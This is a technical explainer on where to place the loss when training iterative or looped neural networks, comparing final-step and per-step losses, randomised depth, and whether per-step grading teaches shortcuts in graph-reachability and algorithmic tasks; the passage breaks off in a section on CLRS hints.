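# Final-step and per-step losses in iterative networks, and whether per-step losses teach shortcuts

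## How an iterative network is trained, and where the loss can be placed

An iterative network is a neural network that applies one block of layers many times to the same problem before producing an answer. In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own weights, and the number of layers fixes how much computation every problem gets. An iterative network reuses the same weights on every pass, so it can run for four passes on an easy problem and forty on a hard one without adding weights. Researchers have built such networks to solve Sudoku puzzles, find paths through graphs and predict text. When the block consists of transformer layers, the kind used in large language models, the network is usually called a looped or recurrent-depth transformer. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models of this type.

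Iterative networks are appealing because many problems can be solved by repeating one operation. For example, you can find the end of a chain of links by following one link at a time. A network that has learned to follow a link could in principle handle chains longer than any in its training data by running for more passes. Whether it learns that operation or a shortcut depends partly on which of its answers count toward the loss. A loss on only the final answer doesn't directly constrain how the network uses its earlier passes. A loss on the answer after every pass gives more guidance, but it may also reward guesses made before the network has run enough passes to work out the answer.

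### The network and its error signal

Write x for the problem and h(t) for the hidden state after t passes, an array of numbers that carries everything the network has computed so far. Two equations describe the network:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

a(t) = R(h(t))

F is the shared block, and each application of it is a step (papers also say loop, iteration or recurrence). The readout, R, can turn the hidden state after any step t into an answer a(t), which is normally a probability for each possible answer. Some designs give F the problem only at the start. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) feed it in again at every step of their 3.5-billion-parameter language model, Huginn. They argue that the process would otherwise be unstable and its result would depend only on where it started.

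Training compares an answer a from the network with the correct answer y and computes a loss ℓ(a, y). The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Every step uses the same weights, so backpropagation adds up the contributions from all the steps.

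The error signal from a loss after step 32 has to pass back through 31 applications of F to reach step 1, and each application multiplies it by a matrix. If each multiplication shrinks the signal by a fifth, about a thousandth of it reaches step 1. This vanishing gradient problem is one reason to put a loss on intermediate answers too, since the signal from a loss after step 1 reaches step 1 directly. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) gives this reason for putting a loss on all 32 steps of a Sudoku solver, and adds that using the same target at every step encourages the network to settle on an answer and stay there. The other common reason is that a network that may stop early needs useful answers at early steps.

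Both reasons apply to the bird-identification system in *Dynamic Computational Time for Visual Attention* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017). The system looks at one region of a photograph per step and decides when to stop, so any step might have to supply the answer. Li and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed number of steps. Without a loss at every step, accuracy fell from 79.9% for a one-step network to 74.7% for a six-step one. When they added per-step losses, accuracy instead rose with more steps, to 81.8%. The vanishing gradient is probably not the whole explanation, because the system learned where to look by reinforcement learning, which is itself difficult over long sequences. Language models show the early-answer benefit more clearly. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) found that a loss at each of four loops made the early exits usable, while a loss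 after only the fourth did not.

### Four choices that the labels run together

Training an iterative network involves choosing which steps to apply the loss to, what targets to use, how many steps to run, and how far back to propagate the error. The terms "final-step" and "per-step" describe only the first choice, so two experiments with the same label can differ in the other three.

Most ways of choosing the graded steps fit one formula, for a network that runs T steps:

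L = w(1)·ℓ(a(1), y(1)) + w(2)·ℓ(a(2), y(2)) + … + w(T)·ℓ(a(T), y(T))

Here w(t) is the weight on step t and y(t) is the target for that step. A final-step loss sets w(T) to 1 and every other weight to 0, so L = ℓ(a(T), y). The simplest per-step loss sets every weight to 1/T. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of language models that fill in blanked-out words, defines two intermediate versions, one with unequal weights and one that applies the loss only to the last k steps. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, mixes the final-step and per-step losses using a single number α, giving weight 1 − α to the final-step loss and α to the average over all steps.

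The weights need not be constants. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, have the network output a probability λ(t) of halting at step t if it has not halted already. The chance of halting exactly at step t is then

p(t) = λ(t)·(1 − λ(1))·(1 − λ(2))·…·(1 − λ(t−1))

and these probabilities serve as the weights, with an extra term that keeps them close to a chosen distribution. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Depth*, put all the weight on whichever step has the lowest loss, which suits puzzles with several valid solutions because different steps can then produce different ones.

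The choice of target matters as much as the weights. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which the network reads a scrambled list of rules (Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve, Eve passes to Kai) and must identify who comes three passes after Ben. With step-specific targets, the target is Max at step 1, Eve at step 2 and Kai at step 3, so y(t) is what a correct algorithm would hold after t steps. With repeated-answer targets, the target is Kai at all three steps, so y(t) = y. Step-specific targets require someone to know the algorithm and write out its intermediate results. Repeated-answer targets are common on puzzles and ordinary text because they need only the answer.

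Repeated-answer losses also train early steps to produce an answer they may be unable to compute. Suppose that each step can follow only one link. After step 1 the network has got only as far as Max, but the target is already Kai. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network's output matches how often each name is the answer, given the information available so far. If names that appear often in the rules are more likely to be answers, learning this lowers the loss. So a repeated-answer loss on an early step rewards statistical guessing whenever the data contain a pattern that helps predict the answer. Guessing at step 1 does no harm by itself, since the network could still compute the answer by step 3. But learning to guess might use up capacity or alter the hidden state at the expense of that computation.

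The third choice is the number of steps, which can be fixed, matched to the problem, or random. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a fixed number, training a block for K = 3 steps on every example and computing the loss only on the last step, so that L = ℓ(a(3), y). When the number of steps matches the problem, L = ℓ(a(n(x)), y), where n(x) is the number of operations that problem x requires, sometimes plus a few spare steps. Under randomised depth, the designer draws T from a distribution p for each example or batch and minimises the average of ℓ(a(T), y) over the draws. Huginn's distribution has a mean of about 32 steps, with most draws below the mean and an occasional draw far above it.

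Last comes the reach of the gradient. Full backpropagation sends the error through every step that the network ran. Truncated gradients stop after the last k, which saves memory. In symbols, the designer treats h(T−k) as a constant c and uses

L = ℓ(R(F applied k times to c), y)

This loss has the same value as before, but its gradient omits the contributions of steps 1 to T−k. Huginn computes the loss only at the final step and backpropagates it through the last eight, so in a 32-step run the first 24 steps receive no direct training signal, although they use the same weights that the last eight update. (The "truncated" loss in *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* instead leaves early steps out of the loss, which does not determine how far back the gradient goes.) *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) varied only the gradient path, keeping examples, exits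 and loss weights the same, and truncation impeded learning in that setting. Comparisons of loss placement should therefore keep the gradient path fixed.

### Randomised depth is a weighted per-step loss

Randomised depth with a final-step loss looks like the opposite of grading every step, since each run of the network produces one graded answer. On average the two are the same kind of objective. Let p(t) be the probability that the network stops after step t, and N the largest number of steps allowed. For one problem x with answer y, the expected loss over the random draw of T is

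E[ℓ(a(T), y)] = p(1)·ℓ(a(1), y) + p(2)·ℓ(a(2), y) + … + p(N)·ℓ(a(N), y)

This equation follows from the definition of an average, and its right-hand side is a per-step loss with repeated-answer targets and weights w(t) = p(t). The probabilities do not depend on the network's parameters, so the same equation holds for the gradients. The gradient from a single random draw is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the weighted sum.

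Take depth uniform on 1 to 4. A quarter of the runs stop at each step, and the expected loss is

¼·ℓ(a(1), y) + ¼·ℓ(a(2), y) + ¼·ℓ(a(3), y) + ¼·ℓ(a(4), y)

which is precisely what a designer would write down to grade all four steps equally. Suppose the problem is a yes-or-no question that takes three steps to settle. A network with nothing to guess from has a loss of about 0.69 after steps 1 and 2, the cost of a coin toss, and perhaps 0.05 after steps 3 and 4. The per-step loss is 0.37 every time. The randomised loss is 0.69 on half the runs and 0.05 on the other half, and averages 0.37. Randomising is cheaper, at 2.5 steps and one readout per run against four of each, and the price is noise.

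The amount of noise depends on how the designer draws the depths. If each of 64 such problems in a batch gets its own draw, the fluctuations largely cancel, and the batch loss has a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the whole batch shares one draw, the standard deviation stays at 0.32. Huginn was trained with one draw per small batch to keep the processors synchronized. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) switched to a draw for each sequence of text and saw fewer spikes in the loss. In a 140-million-parameter model, the change cut the validation loss after one loop from 8.99 to 3.38, while the loss after eight loops barely changed (2.97 to 2.98). The reduction in noise may not explain all of the improvement, because Prairie and colleagues also revised the depth distribution.

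Takashiro and colleagues provide a fairly direct check of the identity. They fine-tuned Huginn on Python programs with several objectives and a maximum of 32 steps, then tested it on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. When the models were stopped early, their scores depended mainly on whether the loss gave early steps any weight, and little on whether it was averaged over depths or computed at one sampled depth per example. At step 4, averaging solved 6.7% of problems, sampling 4.9%, and training on the last step alone none. At step 8, averaging and sampling both solved 20.1%, compared with 13.4% for last-step training. By step 32, all three scored between 26.8% and 28.7%, a spread of about three problems.

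Training recipes should be compared by how much weight they give each step, because their names can mislead. Chen's experiment on graph reachability is an example. The task is to say whether a path leads from one node to another, and no training query needs more than five steps. Chen draws the depth uniformly from 5 to 8 and applies the loss only to the last step. Because each depth is equally likely, this "final-step" loss is equivalent, on average, to a per-step loss with a quarter of the weight on each of steps 5, 6, 7 and 8, when the network has had enough steps to answer every training query. The alternative loss averages over all the steps in the run. With the same four depths, it puts about 63% of its weight on steps 1 to 4, when the longer queries can't yet be answered. The experiment therefore compares a loss on late steps with a loss mostly on early ones.

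The same reading makes sense of a result in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (Kolokolov, 2026). Kolokolov trained small language models with the number of loops fixed at 2, drawn from 1 to 6, or drawn from 2 to 4. The lower end of the range mattered most, and drawing from 2 to 4 gave the best looped model. With a range of 1 to 6, a sixth of the objective trains the model to make a single pass sufficient.

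The main condition for the identity is that the computation up to step t must not depend on the depth drawn, so that a(3) is the same whether the network stops at step 3 or continues to step 8. The identity still holds if the block is given the current step number, but it would break if the block were given the number of steps remaining or if each update were scaled by the total number of steps. If the designer matches depth to the problem, the identity holds for each problem x, with p(t) replaced by the probability of depth t given x.

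When a network learns when to stop, its stopping probabilities depend on its weights, so the gradient has a second term for how the weights affect the stopping time. Li and colleagues estimate that term by sampling, which gives a noisy estimate. PonderNet avoids sampling by computing the full sum of the per-step losses, each weighted by the probability of stopping at that step.

Equal expected gradients also do not guarantee equal training runs. Common optimisers rescale gradients, and many recipes, including Huginn's, cap their size, so a noisy gradient and a steady one with the same mean can change the weights differently. When gradients are truncated, the expected gradients match exactly only if the per-step version backpropagates each step's loss through the same k steps as random stopping would.

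### What counts as a shortcut, and how to test for one

Critics of per-step losses say they teach shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it passes any test that keeps this arrangement but drops to chance on one that doesn't. A rule based on shape would pass both tests.

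An iterative network is meant to learn an algorithm, so a shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training distribution without carrying out the algorithm and fails outside that distribution. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained networks to follow eight links through a graph, with a loss on the final answer only, and then read out the intermediate steps. Some runs advanced mainly one node per step and others mainly two, and both kinds reached the right node. Moving two links at a time departs from the obvious procedure, but the network is still following links, and calling this a shortcut would require evidence that it fails outside the training distribution.

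One kind of test checks whether a network beats chance before it has had enough steps to compute the answer. In Chen's graph task, the architecture lets information cross at most one edge per step, so one step is too few to determine whether a 12-link path exists. With equal numbers of yes and no cases, a network that doesn't use some correlate of the answer should be 50% accurate at that point. Chen's networks exceeded 50% when the loss included early steps, so they must have used such a correlate, such as how densely connected the graph is.

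The test needs a strict limit on what information a step can access and on what the readout can compute. Palm and colleagues ran into this problem with bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension tasks. Their network solved all of them with a single step, although the hardest require combining three facts. They noted that the network might have exploited superficial patterns, or it might have gathered all the facts in that one step and left the remaining reasoning to the readout. They could not tell which from the score alone. Even a clear positive result shows only that the early answer is a guess, and the later steps may still compute the answer properly.

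That is why experimenters also test on larger problems, usually with more steps than in training. In a small example, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* trained a block for three steps on graphs made of 4-node paths to mark which pairs of nodes are connected. On graphs made of 16-node paths, the block got every pair right after six steps. It missed connections when run for too few steps and reported connections that did not exist when run for too many. Someone who tested only one step count might have concluded that the network had learned nothing general.

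Success on much larger problems is good evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. Failure is harder to interpret, because a network that has learned the right procedure can still fail if it is too narrow, or if it keeps iterating after reaching the correct answer and loses it. In Chen's task, the narrower networks could not handle 10-link paths under either objective, and widening them helped only those trained on late steps. Attributing a failure to the loss requires this kind of comparison, with everything but the loss held constant.

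The most direct and most laborious test is to change the hidden state midway and see whether the remaining steps respond as the algorithm would. If the state after some step records the current node, changing that record should make the network continue from a different node. Wu and colleagues froze a trained network and inserted a small adjustable layer between steps. The layer could modify each position in the hidden state separately but could not move information between positions, so any lookup of links had to happen in the frozen block. When the network had finished an eight-link walk and was run for one more step, it moved to the next node in 48.2% of cases without the layer and 99.6% with it. A second version of the layer made the same block jump two nodes ahead with 98.2% accuracy.

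They then examined the block's attention patterns, which determine which parts of the input each position reads. They copied the pattern from one run into another run on a different graph. If the pattern selects which link to read, the second run should look up the first run's node in its own graph and give an answer that neither run had given. It did so in 77.8% of cases. A network that merely matched surface statistics would be unlikely to produce that answer.

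Interventions have a weakness too. They show what a block can do when manipulated, which may differ from what it does unaided. Control also weakened when Wu and colleagues applied their layers repeatedly. With one-node and two-node moves mixed, accuracy had fallen to 10.1% by the eighth extra step.

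## Graph reachability: the experiment that found a shortcut

The clearest evidence that grading early answers can teach a network to guess comes from Chen's graph experiment. The task is to determine whether one node of a graph can be reached from another by following edges. Chen trained the network on paths of one to five edges, or hops, and tested it on paths of up to twelve. When early answers counted toward the loss, the network beat chance on 12-hop queries after a single step, too early to have found a path. It also failed on 10-hop paths, which networks trained on the last answer alone could mostly solve. The experiment doesn't establish that the guessing caused this failure.

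### One edge per step

The shared block is one transformer layer with fewer than a million parameters. Each node of the graph has its own vector, whose length (the network's width) is 128, 256 or 384. At every step, the block uses attention to pass information between nodes, then updates each node's vector separately.

A mask limits which nodes can read from which. Attention normally gives node i a score for every node j and turns the scores into reading weights. Chen adds a mask term M(i, j) first:

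weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i)·k(j)/√d + M(i, j) ]

Here q(i) and k(j) are vectors, each with d entries, that the block computes from the states of nodes i and j. M(i, j) is zero where an edge lets i read from j. Elsewhere it is negative enough to make the weight zero, so information can cross at most one edge per step.

In the chain A–B–C–D–E, whether A connects to E is a 4-hop query. A network could answer it by marking A and spreading the mark. At step 1, B reads A and picks up the mark. C can read only B and D, and neither had the mark when the step began, so C gets it at step 2, D at step 3 and E at step 4.

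If the edge between A and B is deleted, the correct answer becomes no. E's state after steps 1, 2 and 3 does not change, because the effect of the missing edge spreads no faster than the mark would have. A readout that uses only E's state therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs until step 4. A readout that also uses A's state could detect a difference after step 1, but only that A has no neighbours. The number of neighbours is a useful clue, since isolated nodes reach nothing and well-connected nodes tend to reach a lot, but it does not identify a path. On a 12-hop query, even a readout that compared the states of both ends could cover only two of the edges between them after one step.

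Two other parts of the design matter for interpreting the results. One is a gate that blends each new state with the old one:

h(t) = z·(block output) + (1 − z)·h(t−1)

At the start of training z is about 0.12, so the network keeps 88% of its previous state at every step. About 8% of the error signal survives 20 steps back along this direct route, compared with about a millionth if the gate weighted the old and new states equally. The gate therefore eases the vanishing gradient problem, which is one of the usual reasons for adding per-step losses.

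The other is a step embedding, a learned vector that the block receives at each step to identify that step. Training never ran past step 8, so the embeddings for step 9 onward stayed at their random starting values.

Chen calls the final-step loss "silent thinking" because the network gives no graded answer until it stops. It worked well on this task, where the iterative network at width 128 went from five hops in training to eight in testing. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers, and several times as many parameters, managed only one hop more than in its training data. Letting a network set its own number of steps did not help. It used about 4.5 steps on graphs that needed 8 to 12, and scored 50%.

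### What happened when early answers counted

Chen widened the network from 128 to 256 to compare the objectives, because at 128 no version got past eight hops. The mixing number α is the share of the loss that comes from the average over all steps. All three versions use the repeated-answer target, and the figures are means over five runs.

| | α = 0 (final step only) | α = 0.1 | α = 1 (all steps) |
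|---|---|---|---|
| 12-hop queries, after one step | 50.0% | 69.4% | 65.4% |
| 10-hop queries, given enough steps | 84% | 50% | 51% |
| Mean over 6, 8, 10 and 12 hops, given enough steps | 83.6% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Training accuracy, averaged over steps | 87.6% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The one-step results are hard to explain without a shortcut, since the mask prevents the network from detecting a 12-hop path after one step. Chen suggests that the network uses the density of the graph or the number of edges at the starting node. Either is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show which clue the network uses.

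The final-step network's 50.0% does not rule out that its hidden state contains the same clues after step 1. Its readout was trained only on the final state, so it may not work on earlier ones. Fitting a separate readout to the step-1 states of both kinds of network would test this.

The means in the third row average over large differences between hop counts. No version did better than chance at 12 hops, and the per-step versions were also at chance at 10. For their means to come out at about 75%, the per-step versions must have been almost perfect at 6 and 8 hops, which a guess that is right two times in three can't produce. These networks guessed early and followed edges later, and they had learned to follow edges three hops beyond anything in training. They failed to extend this from 8 hops to 10, and the final-step networks failed at 12.

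The training accuracies also fit a mixture of guessing and edge-following. A network that only followed edges would answer "no" until the mark arrived and "yes" from then on. If half the training queries have a path and the path lengths are spread evenly from one to five hops, this network would be 60% accurate after one step and 100% accurate from step 5, which averages to 87.5% over eight steps (84% if the average is over runs of five to eight steps). The final-step networks scored 87.6%. To reach 96.9%, a network would have to avoid about three quarters of the edge-following network's errors, all of which come from answering "no" when a path exists but the mark has not had time to arrive.

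The paper's first version, from March 2026, drew a much harsher conclusion. It reported that the per-step network scored about 73% on 12-hop queries after one step and about 50% on longer paths with enough steps, which it called a collapse. The final-step network was perfect up to 8 hops. That version said the per-step network's score after one step "mathematically proves" that it had abandoned passing messages along edges. The September revision added the repeated runs, the intermediate value of α and the wider networks, and its finding was different. At width 128, the size the first version lists for this task, both objectives score about 75% in the revision. Either the earlier 50% referred only to the longest paths, or the per-step network did better when Chen trained it again. The revised abstract limits the claim of harm to widths of 256 and above. The body still says that the network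 abandons message-passing, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy at 8 hops.

Widening the network improved accuracy on the longer paths only under the final-step loss. Mean accuracy on those paths rose from 75% at width 128 to 83.6% at 256 and 87% at 384, where each of the five runs solved between 88% and 100% of 10-hop queries. Under the full per-step loss, the mean was 75.1%, 74.8% and 75.1% at the same widths, even though training accuracy rose from 94.7% to 96.9% to 98.3%.

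### How much of the loss asks for a guess

The loss in these experiments is

L = (1 − α)·ℓ(a(T), y) + (α/T)·[ ℓ(a(1), y) + … + ℓ(a(T), y) ]

with T equally likely to be 5, 6, 7 or 8. As random stopping amounts on average to a weighted per-step loss, it is possible to work out how much weight each step gets. Every run passes through steps 1 to 5, so with α = 1 each of those steps gets the average of 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, which is 0.159. Four such steps make 0.63. Later steps get less, because fewer runs reach them.

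| Share of the loss weight | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 4 together | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| Step 5 | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| Step 6 | 25% | 24% | 11% |
| Step 7 | 25% | 23% | 7% |
| Step 8 | 25% | 23% | 3% |

If information has to travel from the start to the target, the network can't work out the answer to a 5-hop query during steps 1 to 4. So with α = 1, 63% of the weight on such a query falls on steps where the network can at best guess from local statistics.

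Shorter paths have fewer steps at which an answer is premature. The answer to a 2-hop query is premature only at step 1, and the answer to a 1-hop query never is. If training paths are evenly distributed from one to five hops, about 32% of the total weight falls on premature answers with α = 1, and about 3% with α = 0.1.

Such a small share probably matters because the late answers become easy. Once the network follows edges reliably, its loss at steps 5 to 8 is close to zero, while an early answer made without any clue still has a loss of about 0.69, the same as a coin toss. If the late loss has fallen to 0.01, then on a 5-hop query with α = 0.1, steps 1 to 4 contribute 0.06 × 0.69, or about 0.04, and the later steps contribute 0.94 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The early answers then make up around four fifths of the remaining loss, with only 6% of the weight. This would explain why Chen found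 a threshold between α = 0 and α = 0.1 instead of a gradual trade-off.

Too little practice at running long can't be the main reason the α = 0.1 networks lost their reach. Each late step keeps more than nine tenths of the weight it had under the final-step loss, yet a small amount of early grading was enough to reduce 10-hop accuracy to chance in every run. The α = 1 networks can't rule out lack of practice, because their steps 6 to 8 get much less weight than under the final-step loss.

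### Does guessing use up the network's capacity?

Chen calls the problem "bandwidth occupation". When the loss includes step 1, a network can either stay at chance accuracy there while it learns to follow long paths, or learn shallow clues that reduce the loss immediately. Chen argues that the per-step loss inevitably leads the network to learn the clues. Once learned, they take up capacity the network needed for the real algorithm and weaken the training pressure to learn it.

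The width results don't fit the capacity part of the explanation very well. If guessing used up scarce capacity, the per-step loss should hurt the narrowest network most, but the two objectives did equally well at width 128. A wider network should also do better under the per-step loss, but tripling the width brought no improvement. The explanation could still hold, because Chen tested only 6, 8, 10 and 12 hops, so a narrow network that could manage nine hops would look the same as one that could manage eight. Guessing may also take up whatever capacity is available, as the rising training accuracy suggests. But at 98.3% training accuracy, better guesses can't add much, and a network with spare capacity should at some point use it.

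The argument about incentives has a different problem. No training path is longer than five hops, so neither loss rewards handling ten. Whether a network can solve longer paths depends on how it solves the short ones. The per-step networks solved the short paths by following edges, since they also solved 8-hop paths. So if grading the early steps did harm, it probably made edge-following less reliable over many steps rather than preventing the network from learning it.

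An alternative explanation worth testing is that the per-step networks stopped at eight hops because of their step embeddings. Training used at most eight steps, so a 10-hop path needs steps 9 and 10, whose embeddings were never trained. The final-step loss gives the network little reason to behave differently from one step to the next, but the per-step loss rewards guessing at step 1 and outputting what it has computed by step 5. A network that relies on the step number in this way might fail at step numbers it wasn't trained on.

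Chen tested whether the untrained embeddings matter by replacing them with zeros, with the last trained embedding, or with new random values. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, which is good evidence that the embeddings don't matter in the networks tested. However, the graph network tested appears to have been the 128-wide one, which can't do 10 hops under either objective. Repeating the test on the 256-wide per-step networks would take little effort and could rule out the untrained embeddings as an explanation.

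Chen changed α and kept the architecture and data the same. The networks began to guess early, and at width 256 they lost their ability to solve 10-hop paths. It is reasonable to conclude that early grading caused both effects. Whether the guessing caused the lost reach is a conjecture that can't be tested with the three values of α, because both effects appear together. If anything, the α = 0.1 networks guessed slightly better than the α = 1 networks, and their reach was the same.

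One could separate the two by building the yes and no graphs in matched pairs, with the same density and the same number of edges at each end, so that no local clue predicts the answer. If the per-step networks then reached 10 hops, guessing would be the likely cause. One could also train the early readouts without letting their error signal change the shared block, so that learning shallow early answers could not interfere with how the network follows edges.

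### Limited reach and guessing under other losses

Networks can learn this sort of guessing without a loss at intermediate steps. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found it in ordinary two-layer transformers with a loss on the final output only, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained the networks on random 20-node graphs to predict which pairs of nodes are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got every pair right on graphs made of two separate 10-node chains.

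The reason was again that some training questions were beyond the model's range. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L edges apart, which is nine edges for two layers. The range can triple with each layer because attention in their design isn't restricted to neighbouring nodes. They also showed that the weights divide into a part that traces paths and a part that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many edges. Training on connected pairs within range favours the path-tracing part, while connected pairs too far apart favour the edge-counting part because path-tracing can't account for them. When the researchers removed graphs with connected pairs more than nine edges apart from the training data, the ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the chains too.

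This suggests that a network tends to learn a guess when it is trained on answers that it can't compute by that point, whether that point is the first step or the last. In Chen's task, a 5-hop query at step 1 is out of range in much the same way as a 10-edge connection is for a two-layer transformer. A small share of out-of-range graphs did no harm in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, while 6% of the loss weight was enough to stop Chen's networks from solving 10-hop paths. These shares aren't directly comparable, though, because the first is a share of the training graphs and the second is the weight on early answers to queries that the same network can solve a few steps later.

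Networks can also have a limited reach without any per-step loss, as the final-step networks did at 12 hops. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* shows how this can happen in a simplified block trained only on its last step. The block learns a single number, γ. It only spreads connections along edges when γ is 1, but when γ is below 1, each step also nudges all pairs of nodes toward the same score. If some training graphs need more steps than the network gets, training settles on a γ slightly below 1, because this nudge reduces the error on pairs that the network hasn't yet resolved.

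The blurring is mild at the training depth but compounds with further steps. After t steps, the part of the output that distinguishes one graph from another has strength γ^((3^t − 1)/2). If training runs for three steps and leaves this part at 91% of full strength, then with the same γ it falls to 75% after four steps, 42% after five and 7% after six. Training for more steps brings γ closer to 1, so the block can run for longer. This block differs from Chen's in several ways, and each of its steps triples the distance covered, so the numbers don't carry over. Still, the example suggests that a failure on long paths doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned a shortcut from per-step grading.

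### The missing comparison

Every loss in Chen's experiment uses the repeated-answer target. On the chain from A to E, the target is therefore "yes" at step 1, when the mark has only reached B. A step-specific target would instead be whether E is reachable within t steps, which is "no" for steps 1 to 3 and "yes" from step 4 on. The network can compute each of those answers by the step that requires it, so counting edges at A would not help.

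The two targets differ only when a path exists but the network hasn't yet had time to follow it. When no path exists, both are "no" at every step, and when one does, both are "yes" once the network has had time to find it. If half the queries have a path and the lengths are spread evenly from one to five hops, changing the target would alter the labels on about 16% of the loss weight with α = 1, and under 2% with α = 0.1. If a network trained with the changed target could solve 10-hop paths, the problem would be those few premature labels rather than grading every step. If it still stopped at eight hops, the premature labels would not be the cause.

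Chen did not include this version. Wu et al. and *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* both use step-specific targets for following links, where each node leads to exactly one next node, but a network searching a graph must track many branches at once.

Gu and Fu (2026) come closest to making the missing comparison in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*. They trained a network to search outward from one node of a random graph. Its hidden state should hold an equal mixture of the vectors for all the nodes reachable so far. One loss compared the state after each layer k with the set of nodes reachable within k hops. Another compared only the final state with its target. They then measured how well the final state matched the correct mixture, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At a search depth of three, the match was 0.69 with the per-layer loss and 0.37 with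 the final-state loss.

The final-only loss did worse even though it directly optimised the quantity being compared. Gu and Fu attribute this to a vanishing error signal, which in their analysis shrinks by a factor of the square root of the graph's branching factor for each layer it passes back through. If every node leads to four others, the signal halves at each layer. So on at least one graph-search task, per-step losses help when each step has a target it can meet.

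We can't infer from that what would happen in Chen's experiment. Each layer in this network has its own weights, and no gate carries the error signal back, so final-step training has a difficulty that Chen's design largely avoided. The comparison also measures how well the network learns a search of fixed depth, and it includes no equivalent of the test on 10-hop paths.

### Early stopping in the other two tasks

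Chen compared the losses only on graph reachability, but used silent thinking to train networks on two further tasks. In one, the network evaluates nested true-or-false expressions. It trained with 4 to 16 steps and stayed above 90% accuracy on expressions nested 14 deep, 1.75 times the maximum depth in training. It was still stable at 24 steps.

In the other task, the network reads shuffled sentences about family relations, such as "Alice is the parent of Bob", along with misleading ones, and has to work out how two people are related. Chen designed the data to block shortcuts. Each chain goes up the family tree to a common ancestor and then back down, so counting the relation words doesn't give the answer. The wrong options also resemble the right one. For example, "grandparent" is an option when the answer is "sibling", because both involve an even number of generational steps.

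The training procedure for this task did less to prevent shortcuts. Chains had two to five links, and Chen drew the number of steps from 1 to 12. If all twelve were equally likely, a third of the loss weight fell on steps 1 to 4. That is about five times the share that α = 0.1 puts there in the graph experiment, so silent thinking in this task regularly applied the loss to early answers.

The results can't show whether the early stops did any harm. In the first version of the paper, accuracy on five-link chains was 63.8% after one step, 81.7% after twelve and 80.6% after twenty. The network did fairly well at six and seven links and gained a little from extra steps at seven to nine. Chen attributes the lower accuracy on this task to the text, which offers no structural hint about which sentences belong together, and that is probably a large part of the reason. Unlike on the graph, a good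 score after one step doesn't prove that the network is guessing, because there is no mask here and one step can draw on every sentence at once. Testing the effect of the early stops would take a second set of networks, trained on the same chains with the number of steps drawn from 5 to 12.

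## Textbook algorithms: training with and without the algorithm's own steps

A program can run a classical algorithm and record its state after every step, which easily provides the step-specific targets that Chen's graph experiment lacks. Most comparisons in this field favour networks trained on the final answer alone, but these comparisons usually change other things besides the loss. The networks that extrapolated most reliably were trained on the intermediate steps and could hold only a few distinct states.

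### Insertion sort as a series of targets

The standard test is CLRS-30, a set of 30 algorithms for sorting, searching, path-finding and similar tasks. In *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) took the algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, whose authors' initials give the benchmark its name. Each problem is represented as a graph, and a graph neural network updates it step by step, using the same weights at each step to pass messages between nodes. The networks are trained on problems with 16 nodes and tested on problems with 64.

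For every training problem, the benchmark also supplies the algorithm's internal state after each step. Veličković and colleagues call these states hints, although the network is trained to predict them. A network trained with hints therefore has a final-step loss on the answer and a per-step loss on the hints, with a separate readout for each.

Insertion sort builds a sorted section at the front of a list by taking one new number at a time and putting it in its place. The network doesn't move the numbers. For each number, it predicts a pointer to the number that comes before it, and the first number points to itself. These are the targets for the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1]:

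| Step | List | 5 points to | 2 points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | itself | 5 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | itself |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | itself |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | itself |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |

With a repeated-answer target, 2 would point to 1 from the first step. In the hint, 2 doesn't point to 1 until step 4, when the algorithm inserts the 1. Two further hints mark the number the algorithm is placing and the position where it belongs.

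The textbook procedure finds that position by moving the number left one place at a time. Veličković and colleagues left those moves out of the hints because a network can compare a number with all the others at once. They tried to make each hint predictable from the previous one in a single step. Researchers match targets to steps in the same way when they train networks to follow links.

Their main argument for hints is that answers alone may not identify an algorithm. Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all produce the same sorted list from a given input, so only the hints distinguish them.

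### Removing hints also changes the computation

In the standard design, the network's predicted hints become part of its next input:

g(t) = G(h(t))

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x, g(t))

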